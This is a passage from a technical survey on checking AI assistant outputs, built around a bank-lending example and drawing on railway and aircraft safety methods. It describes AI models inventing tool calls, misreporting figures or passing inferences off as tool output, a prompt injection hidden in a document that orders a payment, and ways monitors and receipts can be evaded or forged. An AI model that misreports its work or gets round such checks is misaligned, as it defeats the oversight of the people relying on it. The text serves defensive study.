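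5. The assistant writes that the applicant can afford 1,420 and labels this as direct output from the calculator.
6. The checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares 1,420 with 1,240. The figures differ, so the gate flags the answer.

If the assistant had never called the calculator, it would have no valid identifier to cite, and it could not forge a receipt without the key. Fixed code written for each tool extracts the facts in step 2. Someone has to maintain this code, and the checker cannot compare a claim with a fact that the code does not extract.

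The signature is an HMAC, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. The same key creates and checks it, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable if the bank's own runtime both creates and checks the receipts. An outside auditor would need a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make.

The published signature formula also omits the number of results and the list of facts. It covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Under this formula, a change to the number of results would not invalidate the signature, although Basu states that it would. An insider could also change the stored fact to 1,420 and leave the signature valid. The checker could find that change by extracting the facts again from the raw output, whose hash is signed, but signing every field would be simpler.

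Basu takes the labels from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. NabaOS distinguishes direct tool output, inference, comparison, external sources, absence (a claim that a search found nothing) and claims without evidence. It gives the response one of five trust levels, and the operator decides whether a low level blocks the response or adds a warning. The table shows the verdicts a strict gate might reach on a loan report using these checks.

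| Claim in the report | Type of source | What the checker can confirm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The applicant can afford 1,240 a month" | Direct tool output | The figure matches the receipt | Pass |
| "There are no missed payments on file" | Absence | The search returned nothing | Pass |
| "The central bank expects rates to fall" | External source | The runtime fetched the cited page | Cannot tell |
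| "The applicant's income looks stable" | Inference | The receipts contain income data | Cannot tell |
| "First-time buyers usually repay on time" | None | Nothing | Cannot tell |

For an inference, NabaOS checks that the premises exist but not that the conclusion follows from them. The claim that an applicant's income "looks stable" would pass this check even if the applicant's pay had halved over the year, because the receipts would still contain income data.

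### How many planted errors the receipts caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each type. The table gives a lending example of each type and compares NabaOS with the best of the other methods tested, a trained classifier that examined features of the response.

| Type of error | Lending example | NabaOS | Classifier |
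|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | Cites a calculator run that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| False absence | Reports no missed payments when the search found two | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | Writes 1,420 instead of 1,240 | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | Reports three existing loans instead of two | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference stated as fact | Presents "income is stable" as a search result | 82.3% | 72% |
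| Invented source | Cites a web page it never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, or about 24 of 600, while the classifier wrongly flagged 10%. NabaOS's check added about 12 milliseconds to each response, which is negligible for a loan decision or a chat.

The headline detection rate of 91% does not match the rates for each type of error. Each type appeared equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates in the table, which is 87%. The rates for the four languages do average 91%. The detection rate for invented tool calls is also lower than expected, because looking up a receipt that does not exist should always fail, yet about 12 of 200 cases went undetected.

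The test conditions probably favoured NabaOS. Basu simulated the tools and planted the errors in otherwise correct responses. An invented tool call, for example, cited an identifier that did not exist, whereas a real model might write "I checked the applicant's file" without citing anything. Two thirds of the scenarios contained an error, probably a much larger share than in ordinary use, so the proportion of a bank's flags that would be correct cannot be estimated from these results.

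The scheme also relies partly on the model to label its own claims. Claude included the labels in about 92% of its responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. NabaOS treats a response without labels as having no evidence, so with an open model a strict gate might return "cannot tell" for 15% of answers. According to Basu, the checker can still find invented calls, wrong counts and false absences without labels, but a dishonest model could present every inference as direct tool output.

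In responses that NabaOS rated "fully verified", 98.7% of claims were correct. For most of the incorrect claims, the tool itself had returned wrong data. The lending calculator that omits existing loans would cause this kind of error.

Receipts are unavailable when another company's agent runs its tools where the bank can't monitor them. NabaOS then fetches the cited web pages itself, repeats calculations and compares important facts with independent sources. This takes 200–500 milliseconds and depends on pages that may have changed or may block automated visits.

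### A valid record on the wrong claim

A citation and a log can both be valid but attached to the wrong claim. Suppose the calculator returns 1,240 for one applicant and 1,420 for another. An insider changes the first applicant's report to 1,420 and attaches the second applicant's receipt. The receipt has a valid signature and contains 1,420, and the log of the first application may also be intact. Separate checks of the citation and the log would miss the swap unless the receipt were also tied to the first applicant's claim and run.

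In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) join these records. For each claim, their recorder stores the claim's exact position in the answer. In "The applicant can afford 1,240 a month", the figure starts after 25 characters and takes up the next five. The recorder also stores hashes of the claim, the source passage that supports it and every event up to the answer, in order. It records which version of the source the agent saw and whether the agent had permission to see it. Together these form a receipt, which is covered by one further hash. To check the receipt, a verifier extracts the five characters from the stored answer and recomputes the hashes. A receipt from another applicant's run would not match, because its event history and source differ.

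Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions in valid receipts, such as swapping claims, sources or whole runs. Their verifier detected 1,275, and it is surprising that a comparison of hashes missed any. A simpler system with citations, a log and a shared run number caught 95% of the receipts swapped between runs but only 23% of the claims moved to a different receipt. The run number ties a receipt to a run but not to a particular sentence in the answer.

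They then removed one check at a time and repeated the attack that it was meant to stop.

| Check removed | Attack | Detected with the check | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and hash of the claim | Swapping the claim | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Hash of the source passage | Swapping the source | 100% | 3.9% |
| Order of events | Reordering the log | 100% | 2.3% |
| Separation of the test's answer key from the agent | Leaking the answer key | 100% | 1.6% |
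| Replay of the stored records | Changing the stored records | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| Rerun of the agent | Changing the agent's behaviour | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| Source version and access rights | Swapping the source version | 100% | 2.3% |

When a check was removed, the others caught almost none of the attacks it was meant to detect, so a bank could not drop one to save work and expect the rest to compensate. Keeping the answer key separate matters only in testing. Checking a receipt takes about half a millisecond, while rerunning the agent takes about 17 seconds and would probably be reserved for audits.

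The receipts rely on an honest recorder. Hu and colleagues leave the risk of a compromised one to other methods, such as hardware attestation.

A receipt can also be genuine and still not support its claim, because the model may cite a real passage that means something else. Hu and colleagues had people judge 384 pairs of claims and cited passages. A check of the receipt alone accepted 94% of the unsupported claims, so the gate needs a second test that compares the meaning of the claim and the passage.

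The simplest test accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. In the experiment, it accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. It would also accept "The applicant can afford 1,420 a month" when the source says 1,240, because nearly all the words are the same. A stricter version would reject that claim because it requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It also rejects claims that conflict with the passage on any of 23 pairs of opposites, such as "before" and "after". The stricter version accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 12% for a language model asked to judge the same claims and passages.

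However, the stricter test rejected 15% of the claims that the passage supported. A bank that treated every rejection as an error would hold back many supported sentences, so "cannot tell" may be a better verdict unless the test finds a direct conflict, such as two different figures. The test accepted 9% of unsupported claims when they used kinds of wording that the developers had not used to set it up.

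### Marking only the numbers that match

A gate can avoid judging sentences by checking only their numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that a model link each number to an entry in a trusted source. The software that displays the answer looks up the entry and marks the number as verified only if the two match. The model cannot add the mark itself, and a number without a link appears unmarked. The assistant's 1,420 would therefore reach the loan officer unmarked, unless the bank set its gate to hold the answer.

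The bank has to choose what counts as a match. An exact rule would reject "about 1,200" for 1,240, though the rounding is reasonable. A 15% tolerance would accept 1,420, which is 14.5% too high. The bank might require an exact match for a loan amount and allow rounding in a general summary.

The mark also applies only to the number. The figure matches the source in both "The applicant can afford 1,240 a week" and "The applicant cannot afford 1,240 a month". A careful design would also compare the unit and the period, but it could not check the rest of the sentence without interpreting its meaning.

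The software can also copy numbers directly from tool results. *PEN-STACK* (2026) does this for agents that help design genomes. In its test, three families of models without the tool layer often invented numbers when given 70 requests for quantities that only a tool could supply. With the tool layer, no numbers were invented on a matched set of 40 requests, as the design guarantees. The lending assistant could likewise write "The applicant can afford [calculator result] a month", and the runtime would fill in the figure. This would prevent transposed digits, but the assistant could still choose the wrong field, such as one for a joint application.

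### Labels that follow data into an action

If an AI agent can make payments, the bank also needs to control which data reach the payment system. Someone might hide an instruction in a document, such as "approve 1,420 and pay it to this account", and the agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that separates the plan from the data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may receive it. When the program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both.

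In the bank's case, the calculator's 1,240 would carry the label "calculator". If the program added a fee taken from an applicant's email, the total would carry both "calculator" and "email". Before each payment, the interpreter would check these labels against a rule, such as one requiring that the amount depend only on the calculator. Under that rule, it would block the payment because of the "email" label, even if the total looked reasonable.

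The program passes 1,240 to the payment tool as a stored value, so no model has to retype it. The protection is weaker if the second model has to extract the number from a long document. That model could read 1,240 and return 1,420, and the label would still correctly name the document, because labels record only where a value came from, not whether a model copied it accurately.

This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks used to test defences against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. Some requests, such as "Do whatever the applicant's letter asks", cannot work under this design because the plan depends on data that the planning model may not read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES,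 a related system that also tracks labels and can hide untrusted results in variables that the planning model passes on without reading.

A label also does not show that the calculator ran correctly. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that accepts a calculation's result only if it comes with a cryptographic proof or an attestation that approved code produced it. The gate then applies fixed rules to the verified results and records its decision. In the bank example, the payment rule would receive 1,240 directly from the approved calculator, and the assistant's 1,420 could not affect the decision.

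### An answer with a proof that it follows a rule

Each of these designs can trace an answer to the lending calculator, but none would detect that the calculator omits existing loans. A monitor could find this error by checking the answer against a separately written rule. Avni, Dolev and colleagues call this proof-carrying output in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026). An authority publishes a rule that a program can evaluate as true or false for any input and answer. The AI system returns its answer with a formal proof that the rule holds, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

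Tax calculation is one of their three case studies, alongside self-driving cars and recommendation systems. Suppose the law taxes income above 10,000 at 20%. For a signed income statement of 30,000, the system returns a tax of 4,000 and a proof that this is 20% of the 20,000 above the threshold. No valid proof could exist for a tax of 4,200, however convincing the system's explanation was.

In the lending example, suppose the applicant earns 3,100 a month and the bank's rule limits total loan repayments to 40% of income, which is 1,240. The applicant already repays 300, so the rule allows a new repayment of at most 940. The calculator's answer of 1,240 would bring total repayments to 1,540, so the checker would reject it, whether the model or the calculator made the mistake. For a rule this short, the bank could calculate the limit again. A proof is more useful when an answer is hard to find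 but easy to check, or when the rules are long.

Avni and colleagues also record the request, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker in an append-only log before anyone uses the answer. The log stores a commitment, and the user reveals the proof only during an audit. A company therefore could not later replace a faulty proof or claim to have used a different rule. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related system in which the certificate itself can hide private data, so a bank might show a regulator that a loan met the rule without revealing the applicant's income.

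The method's declared limits are substantial. It does not cover free prose, and the rule has to be precise enough for a program to decide in a finite number of steps. The method also does not check whether the inputs are true or the rule is correct. If the applicant hides the existing loan, the proof for 1,240 will still be valid. It will also be valid if the person who writes the rule forgets existing loans, as the calculator's developers did. Having someone other than the developers write the rule lowers this risk, but both could leave the loans out if they work from the same mistaken policy.

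### Inference, summary and free prose

A loan report usually contains more than figures. It might also include an inference (the applicant's income looks stable), a summary (letters from three employers confirm a good work record) and a general judgement (the application is low-risk overall). The table shows how far each design can check these statements.

| Design | Inference | Summary | General judgement |
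|---|---|---|---|
| Tool receipts | Only that income data exist | Only the facts listed in the receipts | Cannot tell |
| Bound claims with a test of meaning | Unreliable unless the source states it directly | Only if one cited passage supports it | Cannot tell |
| Matched numbers | Cannot tell | Only the numbers | Cannot tell |
| Data-flow labels | Only which sources the model used | Only which sources the model used | Only which sources the model used |
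| Proof-carrying output | Only if a rule defines "stable" | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Summaries are hard to check because their support is often spread over several documents. The test by Hu and colleagues accepts a claim if at least one cited passage supports it, but it does not combine passages. It could therefore reject a true summary if the employers' letters each covered only a few years but together confirmed ten years of steady work. A summary can also mislead by omission even when every statement in it matches a source, for example if it mentions two good references and leaves out a dismissal.

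The bank can turn some inferences into calculations. It might define a stable income as one that stayed at or above 90% of its yearly average every month, and have a program test this. The gate could then pass or flag "income is stable" like any other result. The definition would not cover everything a loan officer means by "stable", since an applicant whose contract ends next month could pass.

The checked parts of an answer also need to stay separate from the rest. The payment system could read the amount from a field that accepts only a verified figure and ignore the prose, while the loan officer sees the prose marked as unverified. The two can still conflict. For example, the field might contain a verified 1,240 while the prose gives the recommended amount as "around fourteen hundred a month", which a simple matching program could miss because the number is written in words.

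## Output checks in railway and aircraft computers

The bank's payment system can reject any figure that does not come from the approved calculator. In the 1980s, French engineers built a stricter version of this rule into train control, where a separate device blocks every output that lacks the right code. Aircraft designers have worked on the related problem of how to use a component that nobody can fully verify and replace it in time when it can't be trusted.

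### The vital coded processor

A train-control computer calculates how far each train may go and when it must brake. Electrical interference can corrupt a number in its memory, and a faulty compiler can mistranslate its program. The builders of SACEM, the control system for line A of the Paris RER, dealt with both risks on a single processor by attaching a code to every safety-related value (Dolle, 2007). The code depends on the variables used to compute the value, the operations the processor applied, and the program cycle in which it applied them.

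The method extends an older one, the AN code, which multiplies every value by a constant A. The sum of two multiples of A is also a multiple of A, so any other result reveals an error. This check cannot detect when the processor adds the wrong variable, because that variable is also a multiple of A. *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction* (2016) credits Forin with adding a signature B for each variable. A further term, D, changes every cycle and exposes values left over from an earlier cycle. Lecture slides by Ulbrich (2024) trace the extended code to Forin's 1989 paper, *Vital coded microprocessor principles and application for various transit systems*.

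In a simplified version, the coded form of a value *x* is:

coded value = A·*x* + B + D

Let A be 97 and let D be 3 in the current cycle. The value 5 with signature 11 becomes 485 + 11 + 3 = 499, and the value 7 with signature 20 becomes 679 + 20 + 3 = 702. To add them, the processor computes 499 + 702 and subtracts 3, because the sum would otherwise contain D twice. The result is 1,198. The checker subtracts D and divides by 97, which gives 12 with a remainder of 31, the sum of the two signatures. The remainder does not depend on the values 5 and 7, so an analysis program can predict it from the source code before any train runs.

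| What the processor does | Coded result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two values correctly | 1,198 | 31 |
| Adds the first value twice | 995 | 22 |
| Uses a stale second value, from when D was 2 | 1,197 | 30 |
| Subtracts the second value instead of adding it | −206 | 82 |
| Flips one bit, which adds 64 to the result | 1,262 | 95 |
| Adds 97 to the result by accident | 1,295 | 31 |

The checker misses the error in the last row and accepts 13 as the sum of 5 and 7. Division by 97 can leave 97 different remainders, and only one is right. If an error makes every remainder equally likely, the checker misses it about once in 97 cases. A real system uses a much larger A. According to Dolle, A is around 10^14 in Siemens's applications, so the chance of accepting a wrong value is about 10^−14. This helped keep the rate of dangerous failures below one per billion hours for the whole control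 system of New York's Canarsie line.

Braun and Mottok (2015), in *The Myths of Coded Processing*, reject both the "once in A" rule as a general formula and the belief that a larger A is always better. Hardware errors are often far from random. Flipping one bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the code above catches every single-bit flip. With A = 128, it would miss every flip of a bit worth 128 or more, even though 128 is larger than 97. *Pointing in the Right Direction* (2018) notes that the only known way to find a good A is an exhaustive search. Signatures must also be chosen carefully, because two other variables with signatures 15 and 16 would also leave 31.

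The version used in trains stores the plain value alongside its code, so the program can use the value without decoding it. Dolle gives the code as −(2^*k*·*x* mod A) + B + D. With A = 97, 2^*k* = 128, B = 11 and D = 3, the value 5 gets the code −58 + 11 + 3 = −44. The check multiplies 5 by 128, adds −44 and divides by 97, which leaves a remainder of 14, the sum of B and D. If interference turns the 5 into a 6, the remainder is 45.

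At the end of each cycle, a separate device called the dynamic controller compares the signatures from the run with the predicted ones. If they differ, it sets all outputs to their restrictive state. Engineers designed it so that its own faults also lead to a safe state. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) gives the main safety measure as stopping all trains and cutting the traction power. A false alarm therefore delays passengers but does not cause a collision.

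Comparing the signatures with the prediction can also reveal compiler faults. Siemens used a commercial Ada compiler and wrote the analysis program separately, so the two are unlikely to share a fault, and a mistranslated program should produce signatures that differ from the prediction. Replay through the same compiler lacks this protection. Similarly, Schiffel's *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* (2011) argues that arithmetic codes can detect permanent hardware faults more easily than repeated runs can.

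The extra arithmetic takes time. *Pointing in the Right Direction* reports an average performance penalty of about 90% for adding signatures to a plain AN code, and Siemens moved the coding to a separate coprocessor. The codes also do not protect against tampering, because A, B and D are not secret and anyone who knows them can compute a valid code for a false value. Tool receipts therefore need a signing key.

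### Faithful execution of a wrong program

The coded processor shows only that the computer executed its source code correctly. The predicted signatures are derived from that source code, so the comparison succeeds even if the code is wrong.

The sample program in Dolle's article contains a mistake that a coded processor would execute with valid signatures. A train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. Stated mathematically, the brake must be on exactly when the train and the zone share at least one position. The program leaves the brake off if the front of the train is at or before the start of the zone. Suppose the train occupies positions 80 to 100 and the zone runs from 100 to 150. They share position 100, so the requirement calls for braking, but the program does not brake.

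A formal proof would reveal this error. Siemens writes its safety software with the B method, in which developers state the requirements mathematically and prove that each step towards the final program preserves them. The proof for the faulty case cannot succeed. Dolle leaves that proof to the reader as an exercise, so the error may be deliberate. The Canarsie software needed more than 80,000 such proofs, and a tool completes 80–90% of them automatically.

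RATP, the Paris transport operator, learned the value of formal methods from SACEM, whose developers had written the software conventionally. A formal check afterwards found about twenty design errors. In *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2017) states that the check exposed safety bugs that testing had missed, and reports no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. The record is impressive, but it reflects the codes, the proofs and the testing together, and it comes from the operator itself.

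A proof depends on the requirements being correct. Dolle explains that people compare the mathematical requirements with the written ones by reading them and running functional tests. If the written document puts the forbidden zone in the wrong place, the program can pass every proof, and the train will run through the real zone with valid codes. The bank's calculator has the same problem if its specification omits existing loans.

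### A neural network that defers to an approved table

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of a possible collision and recommend a manoeuvre. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the version for airliners won approval for European airspace in March 2025. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that there is no conflict. It looks up the recommendation in tables that engineers calculated in advance. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, each covering nearly 90 million situations and taking up 944 MB.

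The tables are too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate them. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that 45 small networks needed less than 3 MB, compared with more than 2 GB for the tables. However, the networks tend to make mistakes where mistakes are most dangerous. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of those that did.

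*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) describes a hybrid design that keeps the network and uses parts of the table to correct it. The design divides the possible situations into boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that the network can give only recommendations that the table also allows there. If the proof fails, the designers keep the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's recommendation, and otherwise it uses the network's.

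That study fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built complete hybrids for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored each point where a network was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes.

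| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X updates its recommendation once a second, so speed is not a problem. The saving in memory is less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with at least 4 GiB for a pure table, but that figure is for the full system, and the hybrids replace much smaller tables. The simplified system for turns has about 2.2 million points, so a plain list with one byte for each recommendation would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid. For climbs and descents, such a list would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues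 estimate that a more compact format would shrink that hybrid to 20 MiB, but they warn against using any of their sizes to predict those of a certified system.

Their guarantee also covers only the points in the table. The hybrid rounds each real situation to the nearest point, so whether its behaviour between points is acceptable depends on that rounding. A proof over a whole box also covers the situations between points.

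Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of using a neural network. The diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. Each diagram gives the same recommendation as its table at every point and takes up 1.8–2.8 MB. However, it omits the scores behind the recommendations. ACAS Xu needs those scores when several aircraft approach at once, so the diagrams can't yet replace the tables completely.

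The exact copy also made the tables easier to examine. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that other researchers had expected of the system and found that four failed in at least one table. They leave open whether the tables or the expectations are wrong. A hybrid that matches a table exactly also reproduces any mistake in it.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

The ACAS Xu hybrid needs a reference answer for every situation. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for controllers that have no such reference. A Simplex system has two controllers, a complex one that performs well but has not been fully verified, and a simple, verified one that may be slower or less comfortable. A monitor tracks the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller when the machine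 gets too close to danger.

The monitor needs only a description of the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers call this set of states the recoverable region. The complex controller may take any action, even a poor one, as long as the machine stays inside this region, so the monitor does not have to work out the best action.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for this design, F3269, under the name run-time assurance. The standard covered unmanned aircraft in 2017 and was widened to other aircraft systems in 2021. The complex function can be a neural network that would never pass the usual certification, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which all belong to the trusted substrate, have to meet the level of assurance that the danger requires.

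The monitor has to switch to the recovery function while recovery is still possible. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its recovery function can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor checks the position every 0.1 seconds, and the handover takes up to 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the drone can cover another 8 metres, so the monitor must be set to switch at least 58 metres from the boundary.

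Even 58 metres may not be enough, because the faulty controller is still flying the drone during the delay. If the controller accelerates the drone at 4 metres per second squared, the drone reaches 21.6 metres per second before the recovery function takes over. It covers about 8.3 metres during the delay and 58.3 metres while braking, so the monitor has to switch to the recovery function at least 67 metres before the boundary. A slower monitor needs a wider margin, so it takes control away from the complex function more often when nothing is wrong.

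A designer also has to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If this happened as soon as the drone was 67 metres away again, the two controllers might alternate several times a minute. Requiring a larger distance, or a pilot's approval, prevents this.

The fallback must be safe in the state where it takes over. A train can stop on the track, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its recovery function might level the wings or climb away from the ground. Both actions have limits. For example, an automatic climb that is safe over a mountain may be dangerous below another aircraft.

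### What carries over to language models

A bank can copy several of these rules directly. The dynamic controller releases an output only when the right code is present, and a gate can likewise hold an output while evidence is missing. The cycle number D exposes old data, as the nonce does in hardware attestation. The bank could also run its calculator as coded software. The code for 1,240 would not match 1,420, so the payment system would reject the transposed figure unless somebody had computed a new code for it.

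Coding the language model itself is much harder. The train software performs exact integer operations, and an analysis program can predict their signatures. Coding a language model would probably require an integer version of the model, as cryptographic proofs do.

The lack of a complete specification is a deeper difficulty. Christensen and colleagues could test every point in the simplified tables because there are only a few million to a few tens of millions, and each has one right answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. No table could hold them, and most have no single right reply. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues observe that one generally cannot define a violation precisely in a deep learning system. They recommend testing the system's monitors before use and keeping records that reveal failures the monitors missed.

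Parts of a task may still have a full specification, such as the rule for an affordable repayment. But once the bank has a verified program that applies this rule, it no longer needs the model to produce the number, just as the decision diagrams could make the ACAS Xu networks unnecessary. The model is most useful for reading an applicant's letter or explaining a refusal, and the bank has no reference answer to check these outputs against.

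Simplex requires less than a full specification, so it may suit AI agents better. For an agent that handles payments, the recoverable region could include every state in which the bank can still cancel what the agent has done. The agent would stay inside this region while drafting a transfer, but might leave it by sending money abroad. A rule-based monitor could stop the agent before the first irreversible step without judging whether its plan was good. Identifying the irreversible steps is difficult. The bank can recall a transfer in some cases, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential figure in an email to a customer.

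The bank's monitor often has more time to check an output than an aircraft's. The drone keeps moving while its monitor runs the check, whereas a loan offer can wait in the gate for an hour without becoming more dangerous. This advantage disappears when delay causes harm, for example when the assistant is supposed to block a fraudulent payment already under way.

Choosing a fallback is harder. Refusing to answer resembles stopping the train, but a bank that refused every doubtful application would turn away creditworthy customers. A loan officer can take over, but only if the officer has time to examine the case and does not simply approve the model's draft. A simpler program can take over the calculation if it does not share the errors in the first program's specification.

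## False alarms, missed cases and coverage

Every flag sends an answer to the bank's fallback, usually review by a loan officer. If most flags are false alarms, the officer wastes time on sound answers and may stop reading flagged answers closely. Two rates describe how well a monitor avoids this. The false-alarm rate is the share of traceable outputs it flags. The detection rate is the share of untraceable outputs it flags, among those it can judge.

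### How many flags are correct

Suppose the lending assistant produces a million outputs, of which 100 are untraceable. A monitor with a 99% detection rate flags 99 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 traceable outputs, so only about one flag in 100 is correct.

| Untraceable outputs per million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
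|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct flag, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms. If an officer needs five minutes for each flag, that reduction in false alarms would cut the workload from about 840 hours to 17.

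Showing that a false-alarm rate is this low takes many cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a bank needs at least 59 independent sound cases to set a threshold that keeps the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, all 59 would pass only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 cases and a 0.01% limit requires 29,956.

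A monitor can also rank cases well and still be useless at the threshold the bank can tolerate. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction. One gave an unsafe attempt a higher score than a safe one 92% of the time. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao treats this result as inconclusive because the minimum set in advance was 40 such tasks. It is still a reason to ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate instead of an overall ranking score.

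### Several gates in a row

An agent that handles a loan application might pass through 20 gates, one for each tool call. If each gate has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the gates would stop 18% of sound runs (1 − 0.99^20). At 5% per gate, they would stop 64%.

Errors are often not independent, because an unusual application can cause errors in several gates at once. If each of 20 gates has a 1% false alarm rate, the share of sound runs stopped can range from 1%, when all the false alarms fall on the same runs, to 20%, when no two fall on the same run. The bank therefore has to measure false alarms over whole runs. If errors were independent, each gate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% to keep the rate for a whole run at 1%.

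Gao set thresholds for whole tasks in this way, with ten attempts at each task. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20.0% on new tasks, so setting thresholds for whole tasks did not correct for differences between the calibration and test tasks. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent sound cases, too few for even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the system did not set a threshold.

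### When the monitor cannot tell

Coverage is the share of outputs on which the monitor can return a verdict other than "cannot tell". Suppose it can judge 800,000 of the million outputs, and the other 200,000 come from tools that keep no records. Untraceable outputs are probably more common where records are missing, so suppose that 40 of the 100 untraceable outputs are among those 200,000. On the 800,000 it can judge, the monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

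| What the bank does with "cannot tell" | Outputs held | Untraceable outputs released |
|---|---|---|
| Lets them pass | About 140 | About 41 |
| Holds them | About 200,140 | About 1 |

If the bank lets through the answers the monitor can't check, the monitor stops only 59 of the 100 untraceable outputs. Its detection rate is still 99%, because that rate counts only answers it can check, so its developer should report coverage next to the detection rate. If the bank holds the unchecked answers instead, officers have to read about 5,000 of them for each untraceable one they could find.

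Letting unjudged outputs pass is also unsafe against a dishonest provider, which could avoid a flag by withholding the evidence. The bank could hold these outputs only before irreversible steps, such as a payment, and let the rest through with a warning. It could also track how often the monitor returns "cannot tell", and should investigate if the share rises from 20% of outputs to 30% in a week.

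Some monitors score each answer, and the bank can choose the minimum score it will accept. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a system that releases only answers that score above a threshold and limits the share of errors among them. One of its methods adds a margin for chance to the error rate in a set of test cases. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points if 1,000 test cases score above the threshold, and 13.6 points if only 100 do.

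A stricter threshold usually lowers the observed error rate, but it also leaves fewer cases for measuring that rate. For example, an observed error rate of 5% among 1,000 released answers gives an upper limit of 9.3% on the true error rate, while 1% among 100 gives 14.6%. With the stricter threshold, the bank would have more answers to review and, unless it collected more test cases, a weaker guarantee.

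### Holding every answer or auditing a sample

Unlike a gate, an audit checks only a random sample of answers, often after someone has acted on them. If the bank replays 1% of its outputs and replay detects 99% of bad ones, the audit has a 0.99% chance of catching any particular bad output. If a fault affects 300 outputs, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.0099)^300 ≈ 95%

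The audit still misses the first bad output 99% of the time, and on average the fault affects about 100 outputs before the audit finds one.

| Share of outputs replayed | Fault affects 1 output | 30 outputs | 300 outputs | 3,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Auditing therefore suits recurring faults, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, but not a single transposed repayment figure. The bank could check the tool receipts for every answer, which takes milliseconds, and replay the model's computation for only a sample.

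The calculation assumes that replay misses bad outputs at random. If the checking server has the same faulty compiler as the provider, it may miss all 300. Sampling does not change the share of flags that are correct. With 100 untraceable outputs in a million and a 1% false-alarm rate, an audit of 10,000 outputs produces about 100 false alarms and about one correct flag.

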